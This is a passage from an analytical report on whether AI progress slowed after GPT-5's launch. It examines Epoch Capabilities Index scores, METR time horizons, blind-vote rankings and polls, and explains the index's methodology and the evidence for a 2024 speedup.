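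The idea of a slowdown also reached Washington. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself". The Financial Times and Obsolete both linked this mood to President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, though neither showed that GPT-5 had changed anyone's mind about the sale.

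### Compared with what?

Obsolete objected that critics compared GPT-5 with rivals released in the previous few months but remembered GPT-4 as an advance over much older technology. GPT-3 was 34 months old when GPT-4 came out. Most of the public first encountered language models through the original ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 replaced that model within months.

Epoch AI's index makes it possible to put numbers on this. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, which place GPT-4 slightly higher than the late-2025 table did, GPT-5's advantage depends heavily on the model one compares it with:

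| Earlier OpenAI model | Release | ECI score | GPT-5's advantage | Time before GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 23.8 | 29 months |
| GPT-4o (first version) | May 2024 | 128.8 | 21.2 | 15 months |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 12.4 | 5 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 | under 4 months |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 2.5 | 2 months |

Someone who had kept up with every release would compare GPT-5 with o3 and see a gain of two or three points, while someone who last paid attention in 2023 would compare it with GPT-4 and see a gain of almost 24. The average pace was nearly the same over both periods, at about 9.5 points a year from o3 and 9.9 from GPT-4. Almost all of the difference between the two gains comes from the length of time they cover.

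The small gains are also the least certain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so GPT-5's true advantage over o3 could be between about 1.5 and 4.7 points. The table's GPT-5 score is for the model with reasoning, so a free user whose questions mostly went to the quick model would have gained less than 21 points over GPT-4o.

GPT-4 had not faced this kind of competition. According to an Epoch AI count reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the typical leader has lasted about seven weeks. With so little time between leaders, each improves on the last by a small amount, even when overall progress is fast.

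A better test of a slowdown is whether GPT-5 fell below the trend. Epoch AI has since fitted a straight line to the scores of the reasoning models that set new records on its index. The line gives 150.1 for 7 August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150.0, which is very close given the 90% prediction interval of 147.4 to 153.5. Only the distance from the line matters, because Epoch AI defines the scale so that GPT-5 scores exactly 150. The match looks slightly closer than it should because GPT-5 is one of the 13 models used to fit the line and pulls it a little toward itself.

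Wildeford had a fairer test, because he made his forecast before the result came out. He predicted that METR would measure a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR's figure was 2 hours 17 minutes, somewhat below his central guess but well inside the range. He called the model "a small step for intelligence" but didn't think it was a reason to expect slower progress. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) said that the ability of AI systems to carry out software tasks on their own might recently have grown faster than its long-term trend, in the same month that newspapers were asking whether AI had hit a wall.

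### Comparing the two generations

GPT-5 could be on trend and still be a smaller step than GPT-4. New Scientist maintained that it was a smaller step, at least on many benchmarks. When Obsolete asked the magazine's reporter, Alex Wilkins, which benchmarks he meant, he said that models so many years apart were hard to compare directly, and gave two examples. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

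MMLU and HumanEval were both close to saturation, so GPT-5 couldn't have matched GPT-4's gains even with perfect scores. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, which left GPT-5 at most 14 points to gain, a third of what GPT-4 had added. On HumanEval, GPT-5 reduced failures by a larger proportion than GPT-4 had. GPT-4 failed a third as many problems as GPT-3, and GPT-5 failed a fifth as many as GPT-4. On SWE-bench Verified, which was far from saturated, Obsolete reports scores of 2.8% for GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, and 65% for GPT-5.

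Epoch AI tried to deal with saturation by using different benchmarks for each step, choosing tests that were widely cited at the time and hard for the older model. For the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, these included GPQA Diamond (science questions) and two sets of maths problems, MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME. Epoch then subtracted the older model's score from the newer one's. By this method, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 made large gains over their predecessors.

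Epoch AI had no scores for the original GPT-4 on those three tests, so it used later versions, including one from April 2024. Those versions were probably somewhat better, which would make GPT-5's gain look smaller than it was.

The method can make both steps look large, because choosing tests that the older model did badly on leaves the newer model plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI says it tried to choose fairly, but it describes such comparisons as difficult and subjective. It also warns that equal gains in percentage points aren't always equally hard to make. The comparison is therefore good evidence against the idea that GPT-5 barely improved on GPT-4, but poor evidence about which step was larger.

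Time horizons allow a more direct comparison, because METR had estimated them for all three models on the same set of tasks. With METR's original figures, the two steps look like this:

| Step | Time horizon | Increase | Time between releases | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 9 seconds to 5.4 minutes | 36 times | 34 months | 6.6 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 5.4 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 times | 29 months | 6.2 months |

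On these numbers, GPT-5 was a smaller step than GPT-4, and Obsolete conceded that there may have been a "relative slowdown". But OpenAI also took five months less to make GPT-5. The time horizon doubled slightly faster in the period before GPT-5 than in the period before GPT-4, though the difference is too small to mean much.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised these figures using a larger set of tasks with more long ones. It lowered GPT-4's time horizon to 3.5 minutes and raised GPT-5's to 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR didn't retest GPT-3, but combining GPT-3's old estimate with GPT-4's new one gives an increase of about 23 times between those two models, which would make GPT-5 the larger step.

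That reversal is somewhat uncertain because it mixes results from two sets of tasks. The intervals are also wide, from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation error that affected its estimates. The ranking of the two steps depends on which tasks METR includes, so "about the same size" is probably the most precise answer the data support.

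### Why GPT-5 was no test of larger pretraining runs

GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each new generation had usually used a hundred times as much as the last. It was therefore probably not the decisive test of scaling that Marcus took it to be.

A model could cost less to train than GPT-4.5 and still outperform it. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, reasoning techniques cut the pretraining cost of reaching GPT-4.5's performance from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training costs $2 million either way. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million. The developer can then surpass GPT-4.5 by spending more on post-training. Even with ten times the post-training budget, $20 million, the model would cost $40 million, a fifth of the original total.

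The dollar amounts are illustrative, not estimates of what OpenAI paid. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and GPT-4.5 cost slightly less, which is more than double the figure in the illustration. The tenfold saving in pretraining is also a rough estimate.

The saving also applies only to the final training run. Developers spend heavily on experiments beforehand, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research computing was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 may have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 even if it took less compute to train. And if OpenAI used a larger model to write training text for GPT-5, some of that model's compute arguably belongs in GPT-5's total.

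OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained GPT-5, so all of this is inferred from outside. Wildeford reached a similar view from different evidence. He reasoned that GPT-5 answered too quickly to be running on a model as large as GPT-4.5, and guessed that OpenAI had started from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. He also doubted that the company would have enough chips for a run ten times the size of GPT-4.5's before the end of 2025. Heikkilä and colleagues gave a very different impression, citing unattributed estimates that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, compared with several thousand for GPT-4. But the number of chips can't establish the size of the final run without knowing how long they ran and how much of that time went to experiments.

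If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but it used less than ten times the compute of its predecessor, while GPT-4 had used about a hundred times. GPT-5 therefore can't show that another hundredfold increase would have failed. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said after the launch that there was no reason to believe in "any kind of diminishing return on pre-training". GPT-5 isn't evidence for that either, because it wasn't a larger pretraining run. Marcus could fairly reply that OpenAI's choice to put its effort elsewhere was a concession of sorts, because a company that expected pure scaling to deliver AGI soon would presumably have kept scaling.

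GPT-5 was a better test of a different, more optimistic prediction, that reasoning training might scale up extremely fast and bring very rapid progress during 2025. Some people came to this view after OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, because its results were so far ahead of expectations. Wildeford argued that if they were right, GPT-5 should have been well above the trend. It was on the trend, which he took as strong evidence against the fastest scenarios.

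## Why users noticed less progress than the benchmarks recorded

GPT-5 scored almost exactly what Epoch AI's trend line implied, yet many people who used it concluded that AI had stalled. Users can miss progress that benchmarks record because they compare the answers they get now with the answers they remember, on whatever they happen to ask. Their impressions depend on their questions, which model answers them, how often they get a new model, and what they were hoping for.

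*Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025), published in TIME in January 2025, argued that progress hadn't stalled but had "become invisible to most people". In June 2023, the best model did barely better than chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions, and by September 2024 o1 was beating human experts. The top score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Most people don't do that kind of work, but they do see chatbots fail to count the letters in "strawberry". Users also couldn't try o3, the model that scored 72%, until April 2025, although OpenAI had announced it in December 2024.

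In his newsletter, Obsolete, Lovely objected that critics compared GPT-5 only with recent rivals. By the time GPT-5 launched, at least 136 newer models outscored GPT-4 on one composite of benchmarks. He acknowledged that the hidden gains of 2024 might be smaller than the leap from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

### Easy questions left little room to improve

In 2025, nearly 80% of ChatGPT messages asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing, and only about 4% concerned programming. If GPT-4o already handled the most common requests well, a better model could add little. Wildeford thought models had become "just too good" for the typical user's needs.

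Users may have noticed less progress because the answers to their questions couldn't get much better, or because the answers did improve but users lacked the expertise to tell. A patient who asks about a scan, for example, may find a right and a wrong explanation equally convincing.

Neither version fully explains why users noticed less progress. Ordinary users still ran into invented facts and basic reasoning errors, so everyday answers had room to become more reliable. Some experts with hard questions were also unimpressed. Wildeford mentions Daniel Litt, a professional mathematician who tests models and didn't find GPT-5 noticeably better for mathematical work.

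The ceiling may also matter less as habits change. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* describes a shift in workplace use towards producing things, including edited text and code, where users have more chance to notice that a model is stronger.

### Most people weren't using the best models

Days after the GPT-5 launch, Altman revealed how few people used reasoning models on a given day. The share had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) cited the low starting figures as the reason for the wide gap between OpenAI's expectations for GPT-5 and the public's reaction.

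Wildeford estimated that about 98% of ChatGPT's users didn't pay. Weighting Altman's figures for free and paying users by that split suggests that about 1% of all users used a reasoning model on a typical day before GPT-5, and about 7% just after. These are daily shares, so more people had tried one at some point.

The default model, GPT-4o, had meanwhile barely improved. Epoch AI gives its May 2024 version 128.8 points and its November 2024 version, the last GPT-4o version listed, 129.4. By June 2025 the highest score for any model had reached 147.5. Going by those scores, someone who stayed with GPT-4o missed almost all of a 19-point gain.

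Limited access only partly explains why so few people used reasoning models. Plus subscribers could choose o3 from a menu, but on a typical day 93% of them used no reasoning model. Some probably didn't realize that o3 was more capable than 4o, since the names don't show it. Others may not have wanted to use it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out that reasoning models often take several minutes to answer and that most users don't want to wait. People who were happy with the quick answers had little exposure to reasoning models partly because they didn't need better answers.

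GPT-5's router was supposed to choose a model for users. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and cheaper Go plan to a reasoning model. They got GPT-5.2 Instant by default instead, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

The gap between the default model and the frontier was still large in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6 that May, while the full GPT-5.5 scored 158.7. The frontier had passed 143.6 by March 2025, so people using the default model were still getting progress, but a little over a year late.

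The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. Luna scores 156.2, though that score may reflect more reasoning than free users get by default. The Decoder objected in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that free users still had no access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that what free users could use had only improved.

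### Many small releases hid a large total

The 23.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index reached the public in ten steps, most of them small.

| Release | New record-holder | ECI score | Gain on previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | – |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 1.2 |
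| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 |

Half of the ten steps were smaller than 1.3 points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4o runs from 124.2 to 130.7, so even an index that combines many benchmarks can barely distinguish it from the models just before it, and a person chatting with them was unlikely to notice a difference.

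The only two large steps came from the reasoning models o1-mini and o1, which together added 12.7 points, more than half the total. Hardly any free users were using reasoning models at the time. People who saw little change in the first year after GPT-4 were right: the table shows that the record rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024.

The spacing of releases doesn't fully explain the reaction to GPT-5. Most ChatGPT users had stayed on GPT-4o and then moved to GPT-5 overnight, so they should have noticed a big jump. But many got the quick version without reasoning, which would have made the jump smaller, and some cared more about losing GPT-4o's conversational style than about getting better answers.

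### People compared GPT-5 with what they had been promised

Wildeford thought GPT-5 should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations. OpenAI had encouraged such expectations with its claims about GPT-5 and with its demonstration of o3 in December 2024. When o3 came out, it too seemed underwhelming compared with the demonstration.

Model names mattered as well. Lovely suggested that OpenAI could have called o3 "GPT-5", and Wildeford would have given that name to o1. In December 2024, o1 scored 13 points above the GPT-4o version that OpenAI had released four weeks earlier. If it had been called GPT-5, the same model might have looked like the leap people were waiting for.

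This account is plausible but hard to test, because few people write down what they expect before a launch. It also fits best the people who read about AI every day, since people who haven't heard of a new version have no expectations for it.

### What people chose when they couldn't see the name

In a blind vote, a voter sees two answers to the same question side by side, without the models' names, so hype, release dates and default settings can't sway the choice. If voters still don't prefer the stronger model, it is probably because the question was too easy, they couldn't judge the answers, or they wanted something the benchmarks don't measure.

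LMArena is the best-known site of this kind. By September 2025 it had collected more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models, according to Contrary Research. *ChatGPT-5 beats Gemini and Grok in tests*, in Tom's Guide, reported that GPT-5 ranked first there for both text and coding. Wildeford described its lead over Google's Gemini as slight and put little weight on the result, because he doubted that typical voters could tell a good model from a great one.

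A smaller test compared GPT-4o directly with GPT-5 without reasoning. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5. The people who posted weren't a random sample, but a narrow win is about what one would expect if GPT-5 without reasoning was only a modest improvement.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, builds its Showdown ranking by occasionally interrupting ordinary chats to ask users to compare the current model's answer with one from a randomly chosen rival. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* explains that the ranking corrects for the answers' length, formatting and loading time, because users have strong preferences about style.

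In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* results from autumn 2025, the chat version of GPT-5 tied for first place. The reasoning version ranked 14th of 22 at low reasoning effort, 19th at medium and joint last at high. Counting only the votes on coding questions didn't improve these rankings much.

Scale AI then asked people to write questions specifically to compare the models. GPT-5 with reasoning lost most of its contests against 11 of 12 rivals. It won only 31% of those against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without reasoning, although GPT-5 scores more than 12 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Each comparison had only 55 to 84 votes, so the close results mean little, but the heavy loss to GPT-4.1 is unlikely to be due to chance.

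These voters could tell the models apart and preferred the one with the lower benchmark score, which counts against the idea that people simply failed to notice an improvement. Wildeford had noticed that GPT-5's writing seemed to get worse when it thought for longer, which might partly explain the preference. Scale AI adds that OpenAI had tuned this version for programming and agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), so chat questions may not have tested its strengths.

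### What the public and AI researchers thought

The American public doesn't appear to share the view that AI has slowed down. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults how the pace of AI development compared with what they had expected. 51% said it was faster, 38% about as fast, and 8% not as fast. Any disappointment with the pace of AI after GPT-5 had either mostly faded seven months later or never spread far beyond people who follow AI.

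Other polls measured whether people found the pace desirable. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% chose "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly". YouGov (2026) found 71% and 2% in early May. Someone could believe that AI had slowed and still think it was moving too fast, so these figures provide little evidence about perceived speed.

Many people in these polls weren't judging from experience either. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* reports that 51% of adults didn't use chatbots at all and 24% used them daily. News about AI can make its development seem fast to someone whose life hasn't changed. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans in Quinnipiac's polls who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, but answers about how much AI affected daily life hardly changed.

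Opinions of what AI can do have changed slowly too. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compared answers about several tasks from 2023 and 2026. The share who thought AI gave worse medical advice than people fell by five points. The share who thought AI was better than people rose on only one task, helping students with homework or studying, from 26% to 29%.

AI researchers were sceptical in a different way. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% were mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research; about a fifth were students. When asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76% of those who answered said "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

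After the GPT-5 launch, Joe Wilkins's *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI* cited this AAAI survey result as evidence that progress was slowing to a crawl. But the survey question was about whether current methods would lead to AGI, not how fast they were improving. A researcher could expect years of rapid gains and still doubt that those methods would get there. AAAI also published the survey in March 2025, five months before GPT-5 was released.

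In another part of the survey, 79% of respondents disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, interprets this to mean that people overrated AI, the opposite of Lovely's worry, although the statement didn't specify a direction. Only 36% of the sample answered these questions, and people annoyed by hype were probably more likely to answer.

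### Whether an unnoticed gain matters

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that a gain most users can't detect isn't worth much. Gary Marcus made a version of this argument about businesses, which have more reason than casual users to look closely. Wilkins quotes him as saying that he didn't hear many companies calling the 2025 models much more useful than the 2024 models, despite their better benchmark scores.

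The argument is convincing for everyday chat. If people can't tell two answers apart and would act the same way on either, they gain nothing from the better score. The argument is weaker for science and software, where people can benefit without ever seeing the model's output. For example, a drug can help patients who don't understand its chemistry. Lovely's case depends on this kind of indirect benefit, and in January 2025 he had little proof of it. TIME later removed his reference to a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers after MIT retracted it.

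Marcus was reporting an impression, and some signs pointed the other way. Altman told journalists that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled after the GPT-5 release. At the start of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together projected about $17 billion in annualised revenue by year-end, and by August Wildeford was forecasting $32 billion. Some customers evidently thought the models were worth paying more for, although revenue also grows when more people start using a product that hasn't improved.

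## The speedup in the Epoch Capabilities Index

User impressions and single benchmarks are poor guides to how fast the best models are improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offers a longer record. In December 2025, Epoch AI used it to find that the frontier had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. The evidence for some speedup is good, but the speedup's size and starting date are much less certain because they depend on a few early models whose scores nobody knows precisely.

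### How the index turns many scores into one

The index predicts a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, which specialists in educational testing call discrimination, sets how quickly scores rise around that point. To illustrate the slope's effect, Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

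| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty level more sharply, but it is informative over a narrower range of capability.

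The formula can also compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose that every slope is 0.1 and that an old model scores 50% on an easy test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty. A second model scores 88% on the same test, which puts it 20 points ahead. On a harder test, the second model scores 27% and a new model scores 73%, which puts them 10 points below and 10 points above that test's difficulty. The new model is therefore 20 points ahead of the second model and 40 points ahead of the old one.

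No set of model capabilities and benchmark difficulties and slopes matches real scores exactly, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated the values that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. The calculation left out release dates and training compute, so nothing in the method makes newer or larger models score higher. By July 2026, the index drew on more than 50 benchmarks.

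Benchmark scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A pace of 15 points a year is therefore meaningful only when compared with another pace on the same scale, such as 8 points a year, because the arbitrary unit cancels out of the ratio. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though this holds only to the extent that the assumed S-shaped curve is accurate.

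One number can't fully describe models with different strengths. In the paper, Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Still, the predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers tested the predictions on the same scores they had used to make them.

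Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper and supplied two of its five authors. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index is an independent product, and its code is public, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. In 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method of fitting the index. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The December 2025 and April 2026 tests came before the switch.

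### Two lines and a bend

The frontier on the index is the highest score to date, so a new model moves it only by beating every earlier one. The public index starts in 2023, but Epoch AI extended it backwards for the December analysis and scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Only 17 set a record, starting with DeepMind's Gopher and ending with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

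The analysts compared a single straight line fitted to those 17 points with a pair of straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. They tried 5,000 breakpoint dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest total squared error. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one, because they have more parameters to adjust. To judge whether the better fit justified the extra complexity, the analysts used the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Both measure misfit and add a penalty for each parameter, so lower values are better.

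| Description of the frontier | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI calculated odds of 13.5 to 1 in favour of the two joined lines using the AIC, and 5.7 to 1 using the BIC. That is fairly good evidence from only 17 data points, but not overwhelming. The standard AIC correction for small samples, which the analysts didn't apply, would reduce the AIC odds to about 4 to 1.

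They also checked how much the result depended on particular models. They drew new datasets at random from the original one, so that some models dropped out and others counted more than once, and repeated the calculation on each. In 2,000 such redraws of the frontier, the joined lines had the better AIC 90% of the time and the better BIC about 80% of the time. A similar exercise with the full dataset gave these ranges:

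| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the breakpoint | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the breakpoint | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speedup | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The ranges for the two paces don't overlap, so some speedup is likely. But it could be anywhere from 30% to a tripling, and it could have begun a year earlier than the best estimate.

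*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports nearly the same result, a speedup of 1.95 times with a breakpoint in April 2024. This adds little independent support, because both analyses used much the same benchmark results. In the paper's tests on simulated histories where progress never sped up, the detection method still found a speedup in 38% of cases on average. Finding a breakpoint is therefore weak evidence unless one also shows, as the December analysis tried to, that a single line describes the data worse.

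The pace before the breakpoint is the least well supported number in the analysis because it rests on only six record-holders, and the first of them, Gopher, has an interval from 82 to 110. From Gopher to GPT-4, the record rose by 21.8 points in 15 months, slightly faster than the pace after April 2024. A sceptic could therefore argue that progress in 2024 only returned to an earlier speed after a pause.

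This argument relies heavily on the first 14 weeks, between Gopher and GPT-3.5, which account for two-thirds of the 21.8 points. A running maximum starts from whichever model comes first in the data, so a steep early climb may only mean that the first model was below the true frontier. Starting with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 gives a pace of about 4 points a year up to the last record before the breakpoint, and therefore a much larger speedup. Epoch AI says that leaving out models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions. The starting date greatly affects the size of the speedup, but the speedup disappears only when the calculation includes the very earliest and least reliable scores.

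### Why the breakpoint comes before the first reasoning models

The breakpoint falls five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. Even the latest date in the 90% range is a few weeks before that release. This timing seems to count against the view that reasoning models caused the speedup.

Part of the explanation is probably that joined trend lines can't show a sudden jump in scores. Reasoning models raised scores abruptly and then made them rise faster. Epoch AI later fitted separate trend lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the line for reasoning models starts about 4.7 points above the other. Joined lines can reach that higher level in time only if they start to climb earlier. Extended backwards, the separate lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. So a fit with joined lines would tend to date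 the speedup too early even if reasoning models caused all of it.

Reasoning training probably wasn't responsible for all of the speedup, however. Among models without it, the record rose by only 0.3 points in the year to February 2024 and by 11.1 points in the following year, from Claude 3 Opus at 126.5 to GPT-4.5 at 137.6. Most of the 11.1-point gain came by October 2024, when Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that scored 134.3. These scores are uncertain, but the 90% intervals for Claude 3 Opus (122.1 to 128.9) and GPT-4.5 (134.9 to 139.4) do not overlap.

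Something other than reasoning training was therefore improving models in 2024. Better post-training is one candidate, and GPT-4.5 also had a much larger pretraining run. The index can't separate these causes, since it uses only the models' scores.

### The re-test of April 2026

The December analysis left open whether a smooth curve that steepens gradually would fit better than straight lines or a breakpoint. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight shapes. Three were a single line, a line with an optional breakpoint, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five were smooth upward curves, ranging from one that steepens very slowly to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

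A flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly, so the analysts judged each shape by its forecasts. For the ECI, they first fitted each shape to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far it missed the later scores. They then repeated the process, adding one data point each time. They decided beforehand to rank the shapes mainly by their average error over the six months after each cutoff.

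More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, because a busy period contributes more points to the chart. To check that this wasn't driving the results, the analysts prepared the data in four ways:

- only the models that set a record when they came out
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the record on every day, held flat until a new model beat it
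- a value for every day that rises in a straight line from one record to the next

Their broad conclusions were the same for all four.

They applied this test to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from WeirdML V2 results, and a maths index built from individual questions in several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME.

The first three measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, compared with a single line fitted from 2023 onward. Across these measures, fitting separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

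This is better evidence than the December result, because a shape that merely fitted noise in the old scores would usually forecast the new ones badly. But the separate lines were drawn with hindsight. By 2026 it was clear that reasoning models had mattered, whereas a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line and no data to draw it with. The three measures also overlap, since FrontierMath, for instance, contributes to both the ECI and the maths index, so they shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

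The re-test couldn't establish the exact shape of the speedup, because on any one measure several of the upward curves forecast about as well as the best shape. Progress may have moved to a faster but steady pace, or it may still have been gaining speed, and these possibilities look similar over two years but very different over ten.

Epoch AI points out that "reasoning" is a convenient label for several changes that arrived within a few months of one another. Developers used more reinforcement learning in post-training, models began writing out their reasoning, and inference compute grew. The separate trend lines show that the speedup coincided with these changes, but not how much each one contributed.

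### The measure that didn't speed up

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such restrictions. The results also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change in pace would be hard to detect.

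If the short record explains the WeirdML result, that result is very weak evidence about whether progress sped up. If the training explanation is right, the speedup is narrower than the ECI suggests, because it depends on models working under conditions that their developers trained them for. There is no good way to choose between these explanations with the present data, because the number of models from 2023 is fixed.

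The analysts also warn that all three measures that show a speedup rely heavily on programming and maths, where answers are easy to verify and developers deliberately tried to improve performance. Progress may have sped up less, or not at all, on tasks that are hard to check, such as giving sound strategic advice.

WeirdML adds slightly to this concern. A program can score its results too, so automatic checking evidently doesn't guarantee a speedup. A reasonable reading of the April results is that progress sped up on the kinds of maths and coding problems that developers were training for, and that evidence about other tasks is limited.

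### The near-flat year of 2023 to 2024

The published scores, as Epoch AI had them in September 2026, show how uneven the frontier's rise was around the breakpoint.

| Period | Change in the record | Gain | Length | Pace per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | GPT-4 (126.2) to Claude 3 Opus (126.5) | 0.3 | 352 days | 0.3 |
| February to June 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 3.5 | 112 days | 11 |
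| June to December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) to o1 (142.7) | 12.7 | 180 days | 26 |

The record hardly changed for almost a year after GPT-4, then rose by about 16 points in under ten months. The pace of 26 points a year in the last row isn't sustainable, because it includes the one-off jump from the arrival of reasoning models.

The first row is very uncertain. The 90% interval is 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and 122.1 to 128.9 for Claude 3 Opus, so Claude 3 Opus could easily have been several points better than GPT-4. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores only 121.9, about four points below the March version. If the March version's true capability was closer to that figure, the record rose by four or five points over the year and the flat period mostly disappears. Globaia, a website that charts the index, gives GPT-4 a score of 122 using later data, though that may be the June version's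 score.

No plausible error in the older scores would remove the rise over the rest of 2024. The interval for o1 starts at 140.9, more than ten points above the top of GPT-4's interval.

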